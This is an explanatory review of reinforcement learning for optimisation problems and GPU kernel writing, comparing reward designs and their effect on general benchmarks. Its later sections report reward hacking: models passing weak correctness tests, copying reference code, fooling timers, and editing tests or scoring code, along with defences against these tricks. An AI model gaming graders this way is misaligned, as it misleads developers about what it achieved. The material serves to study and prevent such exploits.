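On the graph and scheduling problems that the imitation model solved, its answers were better on average than those of the model trained by reinforcement learning, so it didn't look better only because it solved easier problems. In the graph category, it gave feasible answers to 35% of the problems, and these contributed 29.3 points to its average quality ratio. The model trained by reinforcement learning scored only 27.8 points across all the graph problems. Since no ratio is negative, it can't have scored more than 27.8 on the ones that the imitation model solved. The same argument works for scheduling, where the totals are 57.2 and 43.5 respectively,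 but not for planning, where they are 16.8 and 28.9.

Which model is more useful depends on whether a program checks the answers. A user who must accept the first answer would probably prefer the model whose answers are feasible 93% of the time. A user who can reject infeasible answers and ask again might prefer the imitation model, as long as its failures aren't concentrated on particular problems.

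*Forge* attributes the advantage of reinforcement learning to exploration, since the model also tries poor and invalid answers, while imitation shows it only good ones. This could explain the higher success rate but not the lower quality. The experiments started reinforcement learning from the original model, not from the model trained by imitation, so they don't show what the two methods would achieve in sequence.

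Adding 17,000 mathematics problems to the reinforcement learning data raised the average quality ratio from 46.6% to 51.3%, while the success rate fell slightly, to 91.3%. The largest change was in scheduling, where the success rate fell from 85% to 72% but quality among feasible answers rose from 51% to 79%. The model can therefore produce better schedules than it did after training on the ten tasks alone.

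### Difficulty stages and repetition

*Forge* goes through its easy-to-hard sequence of problems, known as a *curriculum*, three times to keep the model from forgetting easier problems while it practises on hard ones. With GRPO, ordering the problems by difficulty raised the success rate from 80.8% to 93.1% and the average quality ratio from 37.4% to 46.6%. Quality among feasible answers rose only from 46% to 50%, so the curriculum, too, mainly improved feasibility.

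The effect was smaller in other experiments. With another training algorithm, GPG, the average quality ratio was about 33% with or without the curriculum. Qwen2.5-14B, which has twice as many parameters, reached 77.2% success and a 46.4% quality ratio when trained on shuffled problems, and 78.6% and 48.4% with the full curriculum. In the travelling salesman experiment, the mixture with the most easy maps did best, but only by one or two points.

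*NP-Engine* reports a success rate of 93.0% when the sequence was repeated, compared with 72.6% after a single pass through the data. The single-pass run apparently had less training, so some or all of the gain may come from the extra training rather than from revisiting easy problems.

The 14-billion-parameter model is also the best evidence in *Forge* that graded rewards can improve quality. Its feasible answers had an average ratio of 49% before training, like those of the smaller model, and 62% after. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, which had already been trained to reason at length, improved less. Its success rate rose from 4.7% to 32.3%, and its quality among feasible answers rose from 53% to 59%. The limit of 4,096 tokens may have been too tight for its long chains of reasoning.

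### Reinforcement learning after imitation

For each of seven problems, Jiang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate 500,000 solutions by strong solvers, then used reinforcement learning on at most 3,200 further examples. The model answers without writing out its reasoning. For routing problems, the prompt also lists the two nearest neighbours of each place, which gives the model some help finding short routes.

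Each cell shows the share of feasible answers and their average optimality gap. The last column is for the best of eight answers.

| Problem | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 89%, 2.30% | 91%, 2.32% | 100%, 1.07% |
| Orienteering | 54%, 2.32% | 92%, 4.25% | 100%, 1.85% |
| Vehicle routing | 59%, 6.02% | 80%, 8.27% | 100%, 4.53% |
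| Independent set | 80%, 1.71% | 83%, 1.34% | 94%, 1.04% |
| Vertex cover | 98%, 2.41% | 98%, 2.39% | 100%, 1.29% |
| Flow-shop scheduling | 100%, 2.22% | 100%, 2.12% | 100%, 1.03% |
| Job-shop scheduling | 100%, 11.01% | 100%, 10.94% | 100%, 8.20% |

Reinforcement learning made the biggest difference on problems where models trained by imitation still gave many infeasible answers. In orienteering, the share of feasible routes rose from 54% to 92%, while the average gap almost doubled. The average quality ratio still rose from about 53% to 88% when infeasible answers were counted as 0. The pattern was the same in vehicle routing, where each vehicle can carry only a limited load.

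Jiang and colleagues attribute the wider gaps to the additional problems the model now solves, which are presumably harder. This is plausible. If the gap in orienteering stayed at 2.32% on the 54% of problems the model could already solve, the newly solved ones would need an average gap of about 7% to produce the overall figure. The same calculation for vehicle routing gives about 15%. The share of all problems solved to within a given gap also didn't fall noticeably after reinforcement learning, which supports the explanation.

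However, the same study found that the model's solutions became more cautious, with routes further below the distance limit and vehicles loaded further below capacity. Unused distance can mean fewer prizes, so some answers may have become worse even on problems the model could solve before.

The two scheduling problems are the cleanest test of the quality term because every answer was already feasible after imitation, so differences in reward came almost entirely from quality. The gap shrank by only 0.10 points in flow-shop scheduling and 0.07 points in job-shop scheduling, far less than the variation between problems. Graded rewards might still improve quality, since this training phase was short and imitation had already brought the flow-shop model close to its solver. The job-shop model, however, had a gap of 11% and therefore plenty of room to improve.

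Sampling eight answers improved solution quality more than reinforcement learning did, cutting the average gap by about half on several problems, including flow-shop scheduling. Larger samples reduced the gap further, from 23.3% with eight answers to 20.0% with 64 on standard job-shop problems with 20 jobs and 20 machines. After reinforcement learning, the model needed fewer answers than the imitation model to reach the same reward.

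The gaps in this study are far smaller than those for the tours in *Forge*, but the conditions were much easier. Jiang and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of solver solutions per problem, gave hints in the prompt and placed cities on a map, so nearby cities tend to have the same neighbours. *Forge* used at most 15,000 problems for all ten tasks, no example solutions, and distances with no geometric pattern. In both studies, reinforcement learning mainly made answers feasible. The good solutions in Jiang and colleagues' study came mostly from imitation and sampling.

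### Training a model to write the solver

Massoudi and Apaza (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Time Search*, later achieved a large gain in solution quality by changing what the model writes. They used GRPO with a reward that requires feasibility to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B to write one program for a whole family of problems, which then searches for a good solution to each problem.

Each model's gap is how far its result fell short of the best solution that any solver in the comparison found. When the untrained model wrote 64 programs and a tester kept the best result, the gap was 28.7%. The trained model's gap was 5.0%, and running its programs took 91 times less compute than testing the 64 candidates. Since more sampling no longer helped the untrained model much, the improvement probably reflects better programs and not just more valid ones.

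Inspecting the code gives a fairly specific reason. The untrained model often chose *simulated annealing*, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end, but got the acceptance rule wrong. On one problem family, 99.8% of the trained model's feasible programs used simulated annealing that accounted for the constraints. Correcting a program once improves every solution it finds, whereas a model that writes out a tour has to make good choices again for every map.

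### Newer general-purpose models

Unlike the model in *Forge*, general-purpose models by 2026 often struggled more with feasibility than with solution quality. *ConstraintBench* (2026) gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 optimisation tasks to solve directly. Claude Opus 4.6 gave feasible answers to 49.0% of them, and these answers scored 96.0% on the benchmark's measure of solution quality. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini gave feasible answers to 50.5%, with a quality score of 89.0%. Feasibility varied by problem type, from 0% to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6. For models like these, rewarding feasibility might help more than grading quality more finely.

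Imitation can also teach a model to find feasible solutions on a narrow task. In *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied *minor-embedding*, which means fitting a problem's graph onto the limited connections of a quantum processor. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, without reinforcement learning, on 10,000 problems that exact methods had either solved or proved impossible. The trained model solved 98.0% of the solvable test problems at the first attempt, compared with 61.2% for GPT-5.2. In a second task, colouring graphs with three colours, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 5.9% of the colourable graphs and declared most of the other colourable graphs impossible.

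More recent models still show large differences between tasks. In the combinatorial optimisation section of *EdgeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 37.3 on circuit layout and 12.7 on quantum circuit design, while GPT-5.5 scored 33.0 and 68.3 on the same tasks. *EdgeBench* uses its own scale, so these scores can't be compared directly with the quality ratios in *Forge*.

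## Effects on mathematics, logic and instruction following

Conventional solvers already handle routing and packing well, so training a language model on these tasks may be useful mainly for improving it at other tasks. In *Forge*, Li and colleagues report gains on mathematics, logic, science questions and instruction following, which they attribute to an "optimization mindset", meaning habits such as checking constraints and judging and refining candidate answers.

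### Scores on five general benchmarks

KOR-Bench tests logical reasoning that depends little on prior knowledge. MATH-500 and OlympiadBench contain mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond contains difficult multiple-choice science questions. IFEval gives the model instructions, and a program can check whether it followed them. Every model in the table started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M. The last column, which is not in the paper, averages the scores on the four benchmarks other than GPQA Diamond.

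| Training | KOR-Bench | MATH-500 | Olympiad-Bench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | Average | Without GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9 | 72.4 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 73.5 | 50.4 | 54.7 |
| Graded reward | 44.1 | 74.6 | 32.1 | 37.4 | 79.6 | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| Binary reward | 43.4 | 73.0 | 30.5 | 30.3 | 78.3 | 51.1 | 56.3 |
| Mathematics only | 45.9 | 77.4 | 31.8 | 33.8 | 80.5 | 53.9 | 58.9 |
| Optimisation and mathematics | 46.6 | 75.0 | 31.2 | 38.9 | 79.3 | 54.2 | 58.0 |
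| Imitation | 30.1 | 66.2 | 21.4 | 18.7 | 55.8 | 38.4 | 43.4 |

With the graded reward, scores rose on every benchmark, and the average rose by 3.2 points. IFEval and GPQA Diamond account for about two-thirds of the increase in the average.

The IFEval gain is the most consistent. Every model that Li and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning from this starting point gained at least 3.7 points on it, whatever the reward, algorithm or mix of problems. The binary reward produced 4.8 of the 6.1 points, and training on mathematics alone produced 7.0, so the gain requires neither graded rewards nor optimisation problems. In the optimisation runs, part of it may come from the format reward, which rewards the model for following layout instructions.

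Training on mathematics problems added 5.0 points on MATH-500, compared with 2.2 from training on optimisation problems. Training on both kinds of data gave the highest average, and Li and colleagues call the two "mutually reinforcing", but the combined model scored lower than the mathematics-only model on three of the five benchmarks. Without GPQA Diamond, the mathematics-only model has the higher average.

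Imitation lowered the average by 12 points. Li and colleagues attribute this to the lack of exploration, but the two training methods also differed in other ways, including the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. It was 25 times higher for imitation, so the model may have changed more during training. The imitation-trained model scored 18.7% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that some responses contained no answer the grading program could read.

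### What eight questions can show

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the rise from 33.3% to 37.4% means 74 correct answers instead of 66. Suppose the trained model got 29 questions right that the original got wrong, and got 21 wrong that the original got right. If each of these 50 changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a net change of at least eight in either direction would occur about a third of the time.

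Li and colleagues report no repeated runs or error margins, and their other results suggest that the GPQA benchmark is unstable. Ordering the problems by difficulty raised the GPQA score from 30.8% to 38.9% when they trained with the GPG algorithm, but lowered it from 45.2% to 36.4% when they trained a distilled reasoning model with GRPO.

This instability weakens the case that grading helps on other tasks. The graded reward leads the binary one by an average of 2.5 points, but more than half of that lead comes from 14 GPQA questions. On the other four benchmarks, the lead averages 1.3 points. The possible copying error in the binary run's scores adds to the doubt.

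### Two other starting models

Training on problems ordered by difficulty improved Qwen2.5-14B on all five benchmarks and raised its average from 59.8 to 63.1. When Li and colleagues shuffled the problems instead, the average reached 62.4. The largest gains from the ordered training were 5.4 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.0 on KOR-Bench.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B rose from 53.8 to 58.4, the largest gain of the three models, although it was still the weakest at optimisation after training. Most of the increase came from mathematics, including 8.8 points on MATH-500. But it started at only 72.8% on that test, almost the same as the ordinary 7B model's 72.4%. This is surprisingly low for a model already trained to reason at length, so the test may have cut off or misread some of its responses. If so, training with a 4,096-token limit could have raised the score by teaching the model to finish sooner,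 without improving its mathematics.

Li and colleagues didn't train either model with a binary reward or on mathematics alone, so these results don't show whether optimisation problems or graded rewards caused the gains.

### Does variety of tasks drive the gains?

*Forge* concludes that variety of tasks matters more for general ability than the amount of data. The average was 53.0 after training on three tasks, 52.9 on five, 53.1 on seven and 53.6 on all ten. These averages span only 0.7 points and don't rise steadily, and the only clear increase is the 0.5 points between seven tasks and ten.

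Such averages can vary by more than a point between similar runs. Six runs trained only on the travelling salesman problem averaged between 51.5 and 52.9, though they differed only in the mix and order of easy, medium and hard maps. The best came within 0.7 points of the ten-task result.

These runs are also evidence against the idea of an optimisation mindset. The models learned to produce valid tours, but these were more than three times as long as the heuristic's, so the models improved on other benchmarks without becoming good at optimisation. Conversely, when Li and colleagues repeated the training sequence in *NP-Engine*, the success rate on optimisation problems rose by about 20 points, but the average on the general benchmarks rose only from 53.4 to 53.6.

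In *RLVE*, Zeng and colleagues provide better evidence that variety helps. They trained each of four models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 problem generators ("environments"), with each larger collection including all the smaller ones. When tested on 50 unseen environments, all four models did better after training on larger collections. A single generator can produce unlimited problems, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the difference. However, the test environments came from the same suite, so the experiment shows transfer to new puzzles of a broadly similar kind, not to mathematics exams or science questions.

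### Gains from random rewards

A more basic doubt is whether gains on general benchmarks depend on the reward at all. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and changed only the rule for giving a reward of 1 or 0. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. After 300 steps, it had gained:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
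|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with probability 1/2 | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards can't teach the model which answers are right. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's clipping rule, which stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set fraction, 20% in their experiments. A token with a probability of 0.85 can never reach its ceiling, which would be 1.02, but a token with a probability of 0.02 may reach its ceiling of 0.024 in a few updates. Random rewards would otherwise raise and lower each token's probability equally on average, but clipping makes training favour what the model already tends to do.

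Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, though it couldn't run the code. Of those answers, 61% were correct, compared with 28% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although some runs still improved.

The starting score also depended heavily on the prompt. Adding a paragraph of meaningless placeholder Latin to it raised the score from 49.4% to 68.8% without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including this one. If an evaluation understates what a model can do before training, training can appear to add ability the model already had.

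The effect varied widely between models. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition held after all the tested models were released, rewards not based on the correct answer changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to test problems in the model's earlier training data. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions this explanation because the data it used for training isn't among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. It argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads probability over possible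 next tokens.

Other studies found related effects outside the Qwen family. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) rewarded only the layout and length of mathematics answers, and reached over 90% of the performance of correctness-based training in every model family it tried. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper's explanation is that random rewards can strengthen useful behaviour if the model already has it and the prompt brings it out. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved.

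### How far the doubt applies to *Forge*

All the models trained in *Forge* belong to the Qwen family, but they probably didn't get a 20-point boost. Their starting model is a close relative of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which barely improved in Shao and colleagues' experiments even when rewarded for correct answers. However, *Forge*'s gains are also small, so a weak version of the same effect could account for its 2.2 points on MATH-500.

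The best control for separating this effect from real transfer would be to repeat the training with uninformative rewards. The trainer would keep the model, problems and number of updates the same, but shuffle the rewards among the answers in each group. Each group would have the same set of advantages, but assigned to answers at random. Any remaining gain couldn't come from information in the rewards about the answers. To isolate the effect of grading, a further run could shuffle only the quality ratios among feasible answers and leave the penalties in place.

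The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends baselines with uninformative rewards and tests on several model families. *Forge*'s binary run isn't such a baseline, because its reward still distinguishes feasible from infeasible answers. Given the size of the differences in *Forge*, each training setup would also need several runs.

Even a gain that disappeared with shuffled rewards could reflect better formatting instead of better answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared released models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics with their starting models, using multiple-choice questions from other fields. On one question, a trained model and its starting model both gave the correct option, but only the trained model put it in a box, so grading programs that look for the box would count only that answer as correct.

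Lyu rescored the stored responses with a program that reads a stated answer in either form. For four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, this removed 82% of the reported gain. For a pair with 32 billion parameters, it removed only about 2%, partly because the starting model already boxed its answers when asked. Lyu didn't test the *Forge* models or GPQA Diamond, so the size of any such effect there is unknown. Rescoring the responses with a second program would measure it without new training.

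### Training on 400 kinds of problem

*RLVE* reports a larger experiment, to which the doubt about random rewards applies less. Zeng and colleagues started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving much after more than 20,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems. They trained it on all 400 environments in RLVE-Gym, many of which give graded rewards, and made each one harder as the model improved.

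Training with solution-quality rewards for about 1,100 GPU hours raised the average score on six benchmarks by 3.37 points, while continuing the original training for 3,600 GPU hours added 0.49 points. The benchmarks were AIME 2024, AIME 2025, OMEGA-500 and OlympiadBench for mathematics, LiveCodeBench for programming, and BBEH for logical reasoning.

If further reinforcement learning of any kind could have revealed hidden ability, continuing the original training should have done so too. The comparison still somewhat favours *RLVE*, because this model had little left to learn from the original problems, and any good set of new problems might have helped.

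In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues started from OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had not yet had reinforcement learning for reasoning. They trained it on either the 400 environments or DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 difficult mathematics problems, using the same setup and number of steps. The model trained on the environments scored about 2 points higher on average. It did better on programming, logic and two of the mathematics benchmarks, and about the same on AIME. This is stronger evidence than *Forge* provides that generated problems can improve general reasoning.

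Neither experiment isolates the effect of grading. The environments differ from the comparison data in subject matter, variety, adaptive difficulty and rewards, and many have a single correct answer. To measure what grading contributes, Zeng and colleagues would have to train on the same environments twice, once with graded scores and once with pass/fail scores.

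## How models earn high scores without better solutions

The running time of a program is harder to grade than the length of a delivery route. Since 2025, several teams have trained language models to write fast programs, using a reward that compares each program's running time with a reference program's. The grader has to test whether the program is correct and then time it on real hardware, and models have scored well by getting around both steps.

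### Paying for speed

Most of this work concerns *kernels*, small programs that run on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most of the computing for AI. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, collected 250 tasks. Each supplies a reference program written in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, and asks for a faster program with the same output. Level 1 has 100 single operations such as matrix multiplication, Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, and Level 3 has 50 complete networks. The grader runs both programs on five random inputs and compares the outputs. If they match, it times both programs repeatedly and calculates

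speed-up = reference program's running time / model's running time

Speedup over the PyTorch reference is the quality ratio with running time as the objective value. A ratio above 1 is a warning sign in routing, but here it is the goal, so a false speedup is harder to tell from a real one. In early 2025, the best models beat the reference on fewer than 20% of the tasks.

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train the language model QwQ-32B on 180 of these tasks. An incorrect kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored 0.3 plus its speed-up. The model could revise its kernel over four turns after seeing error messages and timings. Each turn also earned a discounted share of later scores, so a poor draft that led to a fast kernel still got some credit.

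On 100 other tasks, with 16 parallel attempts of eight turns each, the share of tasks solved rose from 56% to 82%. The average speed-up, with unsolved tasks counted as 0, rose from 0.53 to 1.10. Dividing by the share solved gives an average speed-up on solved tasks of 0.95 before training and 1.34 after. The correct kernels therefore probably became faster too, although the model solved different tasks before and after training.

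The team also tried giving credit to kernels that only compiled or ran. The model then produced kernels that compiled but gave wrong results, so the team left this credit out of the final score. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) does give 0.4 points for compiling, as partial credit for near misses, but adds a further 1.0 for correctness.

Training in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) improved the correctness of kernels more than their speed. The share of kernels that were correct at the first attempt rose from 43.7% to 77.0%, but average speed relative to PyTorch's own compiler rose only from 0.73 to 0.81. The reward converts the speed-up to a score between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve, which gives about 0.31 to an extremely slow but correct kernel, 0.55 to one that matches the compiler, and 0.77 to one that is twice as fast. The team attributes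 the small gain in speed partly to the reward's emphasis on correctness and partly to the harder tasks that the model could solve only after training.

### A slow reference

Suppose the model's program takes 5 milliseconds. A naive reference program for the same task takes 50 milliseconds, and a well-tuned one takes 6:

| Program | Running time | Speed-up over naive reference | Speed-up over tuned reference |
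|---|---|---|---|
| Model's program | 5 ms | 10 | 1.2 |
| Tuned reference | 6 ms | 8.3 | 1 |
| A mediocre program | 12 ms | 4.2 | 0.5 |

Under *Kevin*'s formula, the model's program scores 10.3 against the naive reference and 1.5 against the tuned one. The ranking of correct programs is the same either way, but with the naive reference, a program that runs at half the speed of existing software still appears to be a fourfold improvement.

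*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a real improvement that looks larger because the reference was naive. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off its diagonal, by another matrix. The reference program carries out the full multiplication. The trained model's program scales each row of the other matrix by the corresponding diagonal entry, which is 64 times faster. Much of that speedup comes from avoiding the reference's needless multiplications by zero.

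Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, found that a PyTorch setting slowed the references in much of KernelBench. Recent NVIDIA chips have special units that multiply matrices much faster by using slightly less precise numbers. PyTorch uses them for ordinary matrix multiplication only if the programmer turns the setting on, and the references left it off. With the setting on, GPT-5.5's average speed-up on Level 2 fell from 1.67 to 0.88. The model can still beat a well-configured reference. In a lower-precision format where PyTorch uses the fast units by default, its average speed-up on the same level was 1.63.

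PyTorch's compiler often provides a still stronger reference because it can merge several operations into one kernel. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored its 14-billion-parameter model against both ordinary and compiled PyTorch. On Level 2, 25.6% of the model's kernels were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch, but only 1.9% met that standard against compiled PyTorch. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the figures were 26.7% and 3.0%.

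On small Level 1 tasks, though, the compiler's overhead can outweigh its savings, making the compiled code slower than ordinary PyTorch. Ouyang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 beat the compiled reference on 38% of Level 1 tasks but ordinary PyTorch on only 12%. A trainer can avoid this problem by timing both references and using the faster one for each task.

### Wrong programs that pass the tests

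KernelBench's standard test inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. One task asks for a kernel that replaces every negative number with 0 and leaves the rest alone. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned inputs of the tested size unchanged. Since the test inputs contained no negative numbers, the output passed every test, and the program scored a 374x speed-up.

More tests of the same kind wouldn't expose this shortcut. *CUDA-L1* used 1,000 random inputs instead of five, but a program that relies on positive numbers would still pass. Zhang and colleagues instead repeated the test with the inputs tripled, divided by 100, and reversed in sign. On Level 1, this lowered GPT-5.5's average speed-up from 1.37 to 1.17 with the reference unchanged. The sign reversal caught most of the failures. By their count, the stricter tests affected 14.0% of the benchmark's problems and the faster reference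 affected 23.6%, including 2.4% that both affected.

They also removed three Level 2 tasks whose reference programs always output zero. A program that skips the calculation and just outputs zero is correct on every possible input for these tasks, so no test inputs could expose it.

Comparing outputs also doesn't check whether the model wrote the kernel itself. A program that calls the reference matches its outputs perfectly at a speed-up of about 1, which earns a reward of 1.3 under *Kevin*'s formula. Baronio and colleagues often saw smaller models do this. If one answer in a group of 16 copies the reference and the other 15 fail, GRPO gives the copy an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. GRPO therefore reinforces copying most strongly when the model can't yet write working kernels. Tehrani and colleagues list six such tricks, including writing a kernel that the program never runs and running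 a kernel but ignoring its results.

The best-known case of a faulty correctness check involved a search system instead of a training run. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to generate kernels and keeps improving the best ones. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), the company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers then tested the kernels. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a kernel with a claimed 150-fold speed-up was three times slower than the reference.

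Sakana AI's "AI CUDA Engineer" found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, according to a company correction quoted in Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The system's search kept whatever scored well, as reinforcement learning would have.

### Work that the timer missed

A program can also give correct results while the timer measures only part of the work. A GPU can process several queues of work at once, but KernelBench's timer measured only the main one. In *CUDA-L1*'s early training, 82 of the 250 generated programs moved work to other queues, so the timer stopped before the work was done. The overall speed-up appeared to be 18-fold, although the calculations ran no faster. Making the timer wait for every queue fixed this.

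Another exploit was to return a placeholder and calculate the result only when the correctness test read it, after timing had ended. The team now checks, before stopping the timer, that the output is an ordinary block of numbers in the chip's memory.

With these and other defences in place, the trained model's average speed-up was 3.12 and the median was 1.42. A few very large values, up to 120, raised the average. Dai and colleagues also object that *CUDA-L1* trained and tested its model on the same tasks, so the results don't show how well the model handles new tasks.

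Measured run times vary even when no program exploits the timer. *CUDA-L1* therefore times each program for up to 30 minutes, alternating it with the reference in random order. If the speed-up exceeds 3, or is more than twice the previous record, it is measured again on a second GPU of the same type and accepted only if the two results differ by less than 10%. This check catches false speed-ups caused by hardware variation but can't catch those caused by a timing exploit, because a timer with the same flaw would report the same false speed-up on any GPU.

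### Access to the grader and its answers

A model that can run commands and edit files may be able to access the grader. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that some models changed the tests or scoring code during software development and AI research tasks. Others gained access to an existing implementation or answer that the grader used to check their work. These were evaluations, so the exploits didn't lead to further training, but a training run with the same weaknesses would have reinforced the exploits.

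One of METR's tasks was to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, while still producing an equivalent model. A participant in a course project published by BlueDot repeated the task with OpenAI's o3, which cheated in all ten runs. An explicit instruction to do the training and not copy a reference model didn't help. Adding a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the cheating to three runs in ten.

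Ten runs is a small sample, and other wording has increased reward hacking. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists a rate of 80% with the original prompt and 95% with an added request to use only methods the designer likely intended, so instructions alone are not a dependable defence.

In routing and packing tasks, a model that can read the reference solver's solution could submit it and earn a quality ratio of 1. The reference value alone is less useful to the model. Knowing that the best tour is 30 blocks long doesn't produce a tour, and the grader measures the route the model submits. A trainer can reduce the risk of copying by storing only the reference value with each problem and keeping the solution somewhere the model can't read.

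Weak checkers are also common outside GPU code. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal et al., 2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which models work through a command line. Frontier models given only the task description could exploit the checkers of 323 tasks (16%).

### What caps can and cannot do

Many teams limit the reward for very large speed-ups. The *Dr. Kernel* reward starts from 1 + speed-up for a correct program, with the speed-up capped at 3, and *AMDKernelVault*'s speed bonus stops growing at a speed-up of 4. To see what a cap does, consider a group of three honest programs, with speed-ups of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and one false result of 374. Under standard GRPO, the advantages are:

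| Measured speed-up | No cap | Cap at 3 | False result scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.58 | −0.80 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | −0.58 | −0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1.2 | −0.58 | −0.34 | 0.80 |
| 374 (false) | 1.73 | 1.71 | −1.71 |

Without a cap, the false result makes the legitimate programs practically indistinguishable from one another. The cap restores the differences between them, but the exploit still gets almost the same advantage as before. Training discourages the exploit only if the grader detects it and treats it as a failure. Caps work better against occasional timing errors, which the model can't learn to repeat.

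*MusaCoder* (2026) treats implausibly high speed-ups as failures. This stops exploits that the grader's other checks miss, but depending on the threshold, it could also reject real improvements, such as the 64-fold speed-up on the diagonal matrix. Sending these results for review instead is slower but avoids penalising the model for real improvements.

Dai and colleagues replace the speed-up ratio with four fixed reward levels. An incorrect kernel gets −1 and a correct one gets 1. The reward rises to 2 if the kernel takes at least about 5% less time than ordinary PyTorch, and to 3 if it also beats the compiled reference by that margin. Their model trained with this reward beat the compiled reference on 96.8% of KernelBench tasks, compared with 60.4% when the reward was the raw speed-up over the compiler.

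This result shows that finer grading isn't always better. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to outliers and to the raw ratio's bias towards tasks that are easy to speed up. They trained with Proximal Policy Optimization, which, unlike GRPO, doesn't rescale rewards within each task. Tasks with slow references therefore probably had more influence under the raw ratio, and the result may not carry over to GRPO.

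### Checks that caught exploits

*Dr. Kernel* compares training with and without a check that records which kernels run and marks a program as incorrect if none do. With the check, the share of exploiting programs on Level 2 fell from about 20% to about 3% during training. Without it, the share of correct kernels faster than the reference stopped improving after about 50 steps. AutoTriton, an earlier model whose reward only required the code to contain a kernel, produced exploits in about 10% of cases on Level 1, compared with 1.7% for *Dr. Kernel*.

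Test inputs are harder to keep hidden during training than in a benchmark. Even if the model never sees them, the reward depends on which programs pass, so over many updates the model can learn to satisfy those particular tests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models could anticipate their four fixed variations. A trainer could draw new variations each time and reserve a different kind of test for occasional audits.

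They also checked for exploits that their stricter protocol had missed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 separately reviewed the code of all 453 kernels that still appeared faster than the reference. Both flagged the same six, and a manual review found that four were exploits and two were legitimate optimisations for a fixed input size. Confirmed exploits made up less than 1% of the 453 kernels, but this count excludes any that only one model flagged or that both missed. When the team removed the test inputs and settings from the prompt and regenerated the four kernels, the exploits no longer worked.

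In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, model reviewers detected clear cases well on their own, and held-out tests added little. Hidden inputs made a larger difference in *KernelBench-Verified*, perhaps because a shortcut that depends on the range of the inputs is harder to recognise from the code than a program that edits its own tests.

*CUDA-L1* uses a reviewing model only when a reward jumps sharply. The model is given the three most similar exploits from a growing database, so each discovery helps detect later variants. Tehrani and colleagues first run a program that traces whether the submitted code can reach its own kernel, then use GPT-5 to look for subtler tricks. The tracing program takes little compute and gives consistent results, but it can't determine whether a kernel that runs does anything useful.

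Dai and colleagues use file permissions to stop the model from changing the grader's test and timing scripts. They also block calls to PyTorch's ready-made functions and give the model no web access. They don't report in the main text how many exploits each measure stopped. They follow KernelBench in checking correctness on five random inputs, so their benchmark results could still include programs that work only on positive numbers.

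### Honest scores for an incomplete objective

A program can pass all these checks and still not be what the user wanted, because the reward leaves out something that matters, such as memory use. In *KernelBench-Verified*, 28% of the correct kernels that GPT-5.5 wrote had higher peak memory use than the reference. A kernel that runs twice as fast but needs three times the memory may be useless on a chip whose memory is already nearly full. The model hasn't cheated in this case, since the score didn't account for memory use.

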